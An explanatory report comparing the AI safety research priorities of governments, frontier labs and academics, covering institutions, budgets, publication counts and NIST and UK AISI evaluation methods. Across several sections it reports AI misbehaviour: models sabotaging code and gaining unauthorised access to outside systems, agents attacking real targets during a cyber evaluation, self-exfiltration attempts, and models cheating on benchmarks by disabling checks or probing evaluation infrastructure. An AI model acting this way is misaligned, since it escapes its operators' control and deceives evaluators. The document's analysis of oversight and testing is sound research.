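# How government AI safety research priorities differ from those of AI labs and academics

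## Who sets AI safety research priorities, and the terms they use

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, whether caused by an AI system's users or by the system itself. Governments, AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups all do this research but favour different problems. Government bodies put most of their stated effort into testing methods, standards and preventing deliberate misuse. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and many academics focus more on making AI systems pursue what people intend and explaining how those systems work inside.

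The US government tests AI models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since September 2026. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST directs the centre to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for backdoors in foreign systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards and represents US interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The remit does not mention aligning a model with its developers' intentions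 or reading a model's internal computations.

*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems from the alignment team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team works on catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. The problems include how to measure whether a model is aligned, how to tell what a model is "thinking" when it produces an answer, and how people could supervise a system smarter than they are. The key word is "demonstrable" for CAISSI and "future" for Anthropic, so the two seem to differ in how much evidence of a risk they require before studying it, as well as in topics.

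The difference is less clear-cut than this pair suggests. Anthropic offers its list as a "tasting menu" for outside researchers, not as an account of its own work. The list also covers misuse, including better tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Anthropic wants evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities to take place in secured labs in coordination with governments. NIST, meanwhile, has announced key practices from CAISSI for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, a subject that seems closer to accidents inside AI labs than to weapons. The US centre also does not represent all governments. *Our Research Agenda*, from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has whole chapters on alignment and on keeping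 control of AI systems.

### Who controls what

State testing institutes are government teams that examine AI models, often before release. They have expert staff, some computing power and direct access to ministers and security services, but the models belong to the labs. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion and early access to leading models. In the US, NIST announced in May 2026 that its centre, then called CAISI, had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model could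 do if misused. They do this by agreement. Legislatures and regulators have the power to compel them but have used little of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence synthesis guided by over 100 experts, found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

Standards agencies such as NIST control reference methods, the guidelines and measurement procedures that companies adopt because they trust the source. Companies and universities take part through a NIST consortium that had grown to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Public research funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, control grant money for other people's research. One body can hold two of these roles. The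 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests models and also counts more than £15 million in grants among its resources.

Frontier labs control their models, including the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and have the computing power and staff to run experiments on them. They also fund outside researchers. Anthropic pays and mentors fellows to work on some of its highest-priority safety questions, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Universities control academic posts, training and, through peer review, much of a researcher's reputation, but they depend on labs for access to the most capable models. Nonprofits funded by philanthropy, such as the evaluation group METR, control little besides their reputation for independence. Their donors control the money and can have their own research agendas. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy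 AI* (2026), for example, lists the philanthropic funder's research questions for the year and accompanies a call for proposals, which gives researchers who want a grant a reason to work on those questions.

People move between governments, AI labs and universities. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Governments also bring people from labs and universities together to write priorities. Singapore organised an international exchange in May 2026 that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), partly to steer public and private investment. People from labs and universities may therefore have contributed much of the content of an agenda that a government publishes.

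### The main terms

An AI coding agent illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is a program built on a language model that reads a company's code, writes changes, runs them and keeps working for hours with little supervision. A criminal could use the agent to break into a hospital's network. The agent could also act against its instructions with no criminal involved, for instance by copying passwords that its operator had put off limits.

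The hospital case is *misuse*, harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. *Safeguards* are technical measures against misuse, such as training the agent to refuse, filtering its inputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious activity. They are far from fully effective. The AI Security Institute built AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and found that leading models complied with surprisingly many of them even without a jailbreak. If the developer publishes the agent's weights, users can also train it to stop refusing.

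An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers learn what the coding agent can do by putting it in a simulated network and seeing how far an attack gets. They learn what it tends to do by giving it ordinary work and watching for forbidden steps, and what it can be made to do by attacking its safeguards. *Evaluation science* is research on whether such tests measure what they are meant to, and with what uncertainty. This research is hard because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

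*Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An aligned coding agent would not use passwords it had been forbidden to use, even if using them were the quickest way to finish the job. Such failures already occur. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has four case studies from July 2026 that include frontier models sabotaging code, and Anthropic has also assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

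Authors disagree about what counts as alignment research, mainly about whether it includes *AI control*. Control researchers assume that an AI agent may be misaligned and look for ways to deploy it so that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For example, a second model might review every change before it takes effect, and the agent might have no access to passwords. UK AISI has separate teams for control and alignment. Anthropic lists both as alignment research directions, and it uses the word "safeguards" for control measures as well as measures against misuse. Any count of alignment research therefore depends on whether it includes control.

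*Interpretability* explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In an example from Anthropic that also fits the coding agent, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model, could flag when the model is writing insecure code. A monitor that reads only the finished code might miss a vulnerability that the agent had disguised, whereas the agent would find it difficult to manipulate its own internal numbers. But researchers may have to train the probe on artificial examples, and it may then fail on real ones.

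*Scalable oversight* covers methods for judging AI outputs that are too complex for unaided humans to check, such as a change to fifty thousand lines of code. In Anthropic's account, training rewards an agent for the score that human reviewers give its work, because nobody can observe the work's true quality directly. If the agent models human error well enough to predict how the score will differ from the true quality, training can teach it to write incorrect code that reviewers approve. One family of remedies gives reviewers AI assistants, uses the resulting better scores to train better assistants, and repeats the process. Another trains the agent only on tasks easy enough to mark reliably, in the hope that good behaviour carries over to hard ones. Google DeepMind also has a team for this problem, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists under the name "amplified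 oversight".

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot readily stop them. An agent that copies passwords has misbehaved, but people have not lost control of it if its operator notices and switches it off. They have lost control if the agent has already copied itself to servers that nobody can trace. The boundary is blurry in practice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". It also notes that a chatbot that gets round a single guardrail would technically qualify. The paper favours treating loss of control as a matter of degree, and describes a scale from the evaluation group Apollo Research that runs from "deviation" (harm without national-level consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe, and difficult but possible to contain)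 to "strict" loss of control (maximally severe and permanent). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the term, arguing that people can lose control through sheer disruption even if no AI system gains it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records attempts at self-preservation and at self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's systems) in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, and treats them as possible early warnings.

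The same test can measure both misuse and loss-of-control risks. The AI Security Institute plans to measure, with help from its cyber team, whether AI systems could attack a frontier lab's own infrastructure and steal model weights. A human thief could use the same capability. Whether the test counts as misuse or loss-of-control research depends on who the testers assume is behind the attack, a person or the AI itself, so a count of "cyber" work is an uncertain guide to priorities.

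Test results can also feed a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. UK AISI sketched one for the risk that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company would leak sensitive data. The argument holds only if the red team (staff who play the attacker) has drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, the control measures work at least as well in deployment as in testing, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test results to the probability of a real leak.

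### The institutions since 2023

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and released the institute's research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

According to FedScoop, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and its consortium date from 2024. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) gives 3 June 2025 as the date Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would stay within NIST. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial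 intelligence" but leaves the legal definition unchanged for now, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The centre took its present name, CAISSI, at about that time, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using it by 12 October.

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and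 evaluations driven forward*). It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document, on how third parties should run evaluations (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

### Three possible explanations

There are three possible explanations for the difference in priorities, and all could be true at once. The first is comparative advantage, meaning that each party does the work it is relatively best at. Governments have classified knowledge of weapons and attackers, so they test for misuse, while labs study the internal workings of models they own. The second is limited technical capacity. Governments would do more alignment research if they had the people, computing power and money for it, and the US centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*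 (2026). The third is political constraint, meaning that ministers and officials back research they can defend to voters, security agencies and industry, and avoid topics that would lose them support.

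## How research priorities are measured

How much government, lab and academic priorities differ depends on what "priority" means. It can mean the topics an organisation lists in its agenda, those it funds, those its staff work on, or those it publishes on. An agenda states intentions and takes little effort to write. Spending is stronger evidence of commitment, but budget lines are broad and often combine research with other activities. Staff time probably best reflects what an organisation cares about, but organisations rarely publish data on it. Anyone can count publications, but organisations choose which results to release.

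These measures can give different results for a single piece of work. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, tightened the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on). Someone counting agenda topics would file the test under cyber misuse, but the investigation was closer to alignment research and the security changes were engineering. Presumably nobody had planned or budgeted for the investigation or the security changes.

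### Counting topics in an agenda

UK AISI's research agenda of May 2025 has eleven strands. Six concern particular risks:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science (scientific abilities that are useful in research but open to misuse)
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Two of the research areas concern measurement. These are the science of evaluations and "capabilities post-training", in which researchers try to draw out a model's best performance so that tests do not underestimate what the model can do. The last three areas concern solutions: safeguards, control and alignment.

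Alignment and control make up 2 of the 11 strands, or 18%. There is a good case for also including the autonomous systems team, which studies whether models could subvert human control and whether they are inclined to try. That would make 3 of 11, or 27%. Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and safeguards account for 4 of 11, or 36%. By this count misuse is the institute's largest interest, as one would expect from the simple contrast between governments and labs. But only two strands cover measurement, the same number as alignment and control.

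The count gives every strand equal weight, although some were further along than others. When the AI Security Institute published the agenda, its cyber misuse team had already built more than 80 automated evaluations, while societal resilience was new for 2025 and still largely a plan. The strands also overlap. In the human influence strand, for example, the institute describes a game in which a chatbot tries to deceive human players about who they are talking to, and it calls the behaviours involved a critical link in the chain of events that leads to loss of control.

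The choice of document matters even more. UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers and has its own agenda. *Our priority research areas* sets those researchers two challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (control), and designing systems that do not attempt them (alignment). Both concern misalignment, so its share in this document is 100%. Both documents are official, and someone who wanted to show that the UK government cares mostly about misalignment could cite this one without saying anything false. The 18% figure is better for comparing the institute with a lab because it describes the institute's whole programme.

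An agenda also combines judgements about which topics are important and who should work on them. When UK AISI chooses topics, it considers, among other factors, whether a solution is "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". A topic may therefore be missing because the institute thinks it unimportant, or because it thinks a lab or university would do it better. Counting the strands in an agenda does not distinguish between these reasons, although the distinction is very important for the comparative advantage explanation.

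The agenda is now old by the standards of the field. The institute called it a snapshot and said that its list of risks might change. As of 25 November 2026, the institute's blog listed no replacement. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier AI developers most urgently need, but this is guidance for companies, not a new research programme. A May 2026 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee came from a "Model Transparency" team, which suggests that the institute's structure has changed, since the agenda has no strand of that name. The figures of 18% and 27% therefore describe what UK AISI intended in 2025.

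### Counting money

The UK Budget of 28 October 2026 allows a similar calculation with money. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the total for AI security at "£415m+". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released four days before the Budget, also lists the four items that make up that total: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for UK AISI, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield (AI agents that defend against cyberattacks) and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure.

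The total leaves out the Budget's £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, 2026). This spending bears directly on loss of control, and including it raises the total to £455 million and lowers every other item's share.

| Item | £ million | Share of £415m | Share of £455m |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 40% | 36% |
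| Two cyber defence projects | 130 | 31% | 29% |
| UK AISI | 120 | 29% | 26% |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | not included | 9% |

The unit is the only item in the package whose stated purpose is rogue AI, and it accounts for 9% of the funding. It is not clear that this money is for research, because the unit responds to incidents and may spend most of its time containing them. The £455 million is also approximate, because Professional Security reports £154 million for strengthening cyber defences, £24 million more than the combined amount for the two projects in the table.

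A bigger problem is that most of the package does not pay for AI safety research. Of the biosecurity money, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million is for better surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The cyber projects likewise use AI to defend networks. Together these items come to £295 million, or 71% of the £415 million. They show that the government is worried about pathogens and hackers, but a lab's research budget would contain nothing comparable. Comparing the 71% with the share of a lab's safety team that works on misuse would therefore mean comparing national defence with machine learning research.

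HM Treasury says UK AISI's £120 million is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards, so it would be a mistake to count it as alignment funding. The institute has eleven strands of work and has not published how much each receives. There is no reason to think it divides the money equally, since cyber evaluations need simulated networks and large amounts of computing power, while the main expense in theoretical alignment work is salaries. An equal split would give alignment and control about £22 million together, or £33 million with autonomous systems included.

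The Budget figures are also additions to existing plans. DSIT, the department that houses UK AISI, had already planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. If the new £120 million covers the same four years, it raises the institute's funding by half. Budget shares would therefore understate the importance of a body with a large existing budget and a small increase, and overstate that of a new body.

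Outside contributions also make it harder to measure a government's priorities by its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Counting these credits at face value would raise biosecurity from 40% to 59% of the package, but much of that share would come from the companies, valued at prices they set themselves. UK AISI's Alignment Project had reached £27 million by February 2026, but this includes money from partners, so it does not show what the British government alone chose to spend.

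Spending announcements may also reflect the news. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October, two days before the Treasury's release, because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns may have made cyber defence easier to announce, but they do not explain the whole package, because the National Cyber Security Centre had first announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

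### Counting staff time and publications

Data on staff time would settle some of these questions, but UK AISI does not say how its technical staff are divided between strands. Even a full breakdown would partly reflect circumstances, since an institute may test fewer models because it cannot get access to them, without giving testing a lower priority. The US government had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and the UK's AI minister announced on 12 October 2026 that the institute had resumed testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

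What staff publish is a rough proxy for research priorities. The AI Security Institute listed 41 blog posts for 2026 up to late October. About ten announce partnerships, grants and statements or describe the institute's own engineering. Sorted by title and summary, the other 31 include roughly 12 (39%) on cyber, biological and criminal misuse or on breaking safeguards, and 10 (32%) on models that cheat, escape, sabotage work or evade oversight. Another 5 (16%) are on measurement tools and methods, and 4 are on how AI affects people and the economy. The first two shares are fairly close to those in the strand count, which were 36% for misuse and 27% for alignment, control and autonomous systems.

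The agreement is weaker than it looks. Several posts could go in either of the two largest groups, and moving two of them from one group to the other would reverse the order. One such post, from September 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The second group also consists almost entirely of tests of how models behave and attempts to monitor them. None of the 31 posts appears to report new theoretical work on alignment, which has a prominent place in the agenda, though theorists may publish their work elsewhere.

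Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared companies with universities by counting papers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, they used titles and abstracts to pick out papers on safety and reliability, then sorted these into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias.

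Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The universities also published far more on generative AI generally, and safety and reliability made up about 12% of their papers, compared with 15% of the companies'. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so much of the analysis divides the credit between them. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduces the totals by around two-fifths. Although the universities published more safety papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

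The main finding is that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, areas that mostly concern models before release. Companies' attention to bias dwindled, and only academics still studied it to any extent. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms of deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

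Testing and evaluation is one of the two areas in which the companies concentrated, which complicates the idea that governments test models while labs align them. If labs and governments both put testing near the top, the difference must lie in what they test for, or in how much alignment research the labs do as well. A count of "evaluation" papers would not show the difference between a lab that tests whether its model deceives users and a government that tests whether the model can help make a pathogen.

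The alignment category is also broad. Strauss and colleagues define it to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which are standard ways of turning a raw language model into a usable product. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions better could qualify, though it has little to do with the future catastrophes that concern Anthropic's alignment team. The corporate total for alignment therefore probably overstates how much of the work people worried about loss of control would recognise as theirs. The study also includes no government bodies, so it can show that the contrast between labs and governments oversimplifies labs' priorities, but it cannot measure the gap between the two.

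Other choices about what to include have just as much effect. Strauss and colleagues treat ethics and bias as part of safety and include research on deployed products, whereas an earlier count by Delaney and co-authors covers only technical safety research before deployment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats AI ethics and AI safety as separate fields. Its 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. If they had included only peer-reviewed work, they would have missed much of the latest safety research, which often appears as preprints and blog posts. The two totals are nearly equal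 because of how the papers were gathered, so they don't show the relative size of the fields.

Deciding who counts as an academic can be difficult. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists posts at both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues allow each author only one affiliation, so under their rule Kasirzadeh's work would count as either academic or corporate.

### Unpublished and classified work

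None of these measures captures research that organisations keep to themselves. Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep their findings internal, and argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down problems with their products. Their count also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model, so it misses some public testing too. In July 2026 UK AISI described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use. Companies have a reason not to explain in detail how such monitors work, since an attacker could use the explanation. The same is true of safeguards against misuse, so published research may make labs look less interested in misuse than they are.

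The AI Security Institute says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, and its agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science. It works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, whose AI research may not appear in any public count. Most of what governments hide is probably about weapons and cyberattacks, because publishing research on those subjects could do the most harm. If so, governments put an even larger share of their effort into misuse than their public documents suggest. A comparison based on public documents would then overstate the gap between governments and labs by missing misuse work at the labs, and understate it by missing misuse work in government, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

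## Evaluation as measurement science: the standards agencies' approach

Security institutes have reasons to keep their tests secret, but standards agencies have an incentive to publish their measurement procedures, because nobody can adopt a procedure without reading it. NIST has published a good deal on how to evaluate AI systems, and its approach comes from metrology, the science of measurement.

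Suppose a city wants to know how much lead is in its drinking water. A measurement agency would work out how to measure the lead, but would not decide how much is safe to drink. It would first define the quantity, including whether to count particles as well as dissolved lead and whether to sample water from the main or the tap. It would validate the instrument on samples with a known amount of lead and report each result with its uncertainty, such as "12 micrograms per litre, plus or minus 1". It would send identical samples to several laboratories and investigate any differences in their results. Finally, it would offer the procedure to a standards body, where companies, laboratories and officials agree on a voluntary standard.

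AI evaluation often skips these steps. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write for the US centre (then called CAISI) that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Some published results have no error bars. Many have no human baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than an expert's.

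### Defining what a test measures

Lead is a physical substance, but AI evaluators usually want to measure something abstract, such as "mathematical reasoning", and can only observe whether a model solves particular maths problems. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. A model might do well on the problems because it reasons well, or because its training data included the answers.

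In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, an AI agent receives a description of a known software vulnerability from the public CVE catalogue and must exploit it on a target server. Hamin and Edelman reviewed the US centre's internal version and found that some models had instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a machine without using the vulnerability. The automatic scoring counted this as success, so the score combined the ability to exploit known vulnerabilities with the ability to crash a server by any means. Denial-of-service attacks are harmful, but they are not new, and a high score that came from them would be poor evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities.

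NIST's general advice on such problems is in AI 800-2, a draft released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers. NIST accepts that these cannot meet every objective, but thinks they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

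A response from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, objected that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. It drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. A coding agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest is fairly easy to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy, but its owner can never rely on it.

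### Stating the uncertainty

NIST's AI 800-3 provides statistics that can distinguish these two agents. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the document in February 2026, gives a real example. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated the same table problem than the same logic problem, but their results varied more across different table problems than across different logic problems. NIST therefore splits the variance in results into a *between-question* component, from differences in performance on different questions, and a *within-question* component, from inconsistency on the same question.

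The split matters because "accuracy" can mean either performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, which NIST calls *benchmark accuracy*, or performance across the broader set of similar questions, which it calls *generalized accuracy*.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions 10 times each and gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that 0.16 of this is variance between questions and 0.05 is the average variance within a question. The model is fairly consistent, and it gets many questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, and the standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean.

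| Calculation | Variance of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.05 / 1,000 | 70% ± 1.4 points |
| All 1,000 runs treated as independent | 0.21 / 1,000 | 70% ± 2.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | (0.16 + 0.05/10) / 100 | 70% ± 8.0 points |

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the model's inconsistency, which averages out over 1,000 runs. For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are themselves a sample, and a different 100 might have been easier or harder. Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval twice as wide as necessary for benchmark accuracy and about a third as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy.

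Running each question more times barely narrows the interval for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new questions. The interval would be ±9.0 points with one run per question and ±7.8 with unlimited runs. Narrowing it to ±4 points would take 400 questions.

Suppose a second model, with the same variances, scores 73% on the same questions. It is better at this benchmark, because the uncertainty in the difference is only about ±2 points. It is much less clear whether it would also do better on new questions, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker usually cares about generalized accuracy, because the attacker's tasks will differ from the benchmark questions. Even ±8 points may understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats the questions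 as a random sample of the tasks that matter, and benchmark designers rarely choose them that way.

NIST suggests that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each AI model's underlying ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals, but it requires more assumptions. It also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

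The Science of Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works on similar problems. In its agenda, the institute complains of immature tools and "haphazard data analysis" across the field. It wants the team to judge the quality of measurements independently, including the institute's own. The team therefore stress-tests the claims and methods in colleagues' evaluations. It also plans to predict what new models can do before they are tested, using their attributes and the results of earlier models.

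One of the team's main concerns is how to draw conclusions from very little data. A long agent task can take so much computing power that evaluators can run it only a few times. The team is exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which use results on related tasks and models to improve each estimate. For instance, if an agent does well on nine similar hacking tasks, the estimate for a tenth will go up even if the evaluators have run it only twice. This approach, which is close to the idea behind NIST's mixed models, works only if the tasks are in fact related.

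UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 agent transcripts and reports refusals and faults in tool use. Both can lower a score without showing that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### When models cheat

Confidence intervals account for chance, but not for the possibility that a model scored well in a way the test's designers did not intend. AI developers have known this problem for years as "reward hacking", in which training rewards a system for exploiting a loophole in its task. It now also affects evaluations, particularly of agents, which can search the internet and run code.

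In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported that the US centre had built an AI tool to search its old evaluation records for cheating. They divided the cheating they found into two categories. In *solution contamination*, a model obtains information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Besides CVE-Bench, they reported results for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software.

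| Benchmark | What models did | Type of cheating | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
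| CVE-Bench | Crashed the server | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The percentages are lower bounds. Most are small enough to ignore, but the figure for CVE-Bench would raise an average score by nearly 5 points, far more than the ±1.4 points of uncertainty in the example above. An evaluator could therefore report a narrow interval that did not contain the true value.

The US centre counts a shortcut as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model "understood" about the rules. NIST explains that the score is misleading either way. Under this definition, evaluators are partly to blame for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the centre's instructions were unclear. The CVE-Bench prompt did not require models to use the specified vulnerability. It also prohibited looking up "any additional information", although the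 centre considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher might. With rules like these, a benchmark partly measures how a model interprets instructions. The centre rewrote the prompt, took its coding evaluations offline and restricted its cyber evaluations to approved websites and software installation.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis, which included models released in 2026, attempted to cheat in some cyber evaluations. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but the institute believes it could have worked against less secure systems.

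The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST warned that cheating might increase if more capable models find new ways to do it. It cited a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. UK AISI found no clear trend in its own tests and thinks that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. The British and American rates are not comparable, because UK AISI counted attempts to break the rules or leave the task's scope, while the US centre counted successes. Even if the rate stays constant, cheating could become a more serious problem, because a more capable model may do more damage when it cheats and be harder to catch.

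### Comparing results between laboratories

AI evaluators can share a benchmark, much as chemists send each other samples of the same water, but they may still run it in different ways. While looking for cheating, the US centre discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The documentation did not specify which was correct. The centre found out only by reading records the other evaluators had published, and it now recommends publishing such records, or at least the settings of each test.

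NIST has also begun to serve as a shared testing laboratory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme called AITE, launched in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data their developers have never seen. Researchers can contribute a dataset and receive a comparison of leading models in return. NIST gives every model the same test under the same conditions, and developers cannot train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. But keeping the test data secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the tests, so developers have to trust NIST.

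The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members that the UK coordinates, is trying to get evaluators in different countries to work in similar ways. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, after meeting with industry in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the preliminary consensus reflects many of the US centre's efforts.

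The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a fuller document from July, takes its principles for designing a test from AI 800-2. Results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The network also advises evaluators to:

- define what they are measuring before they start
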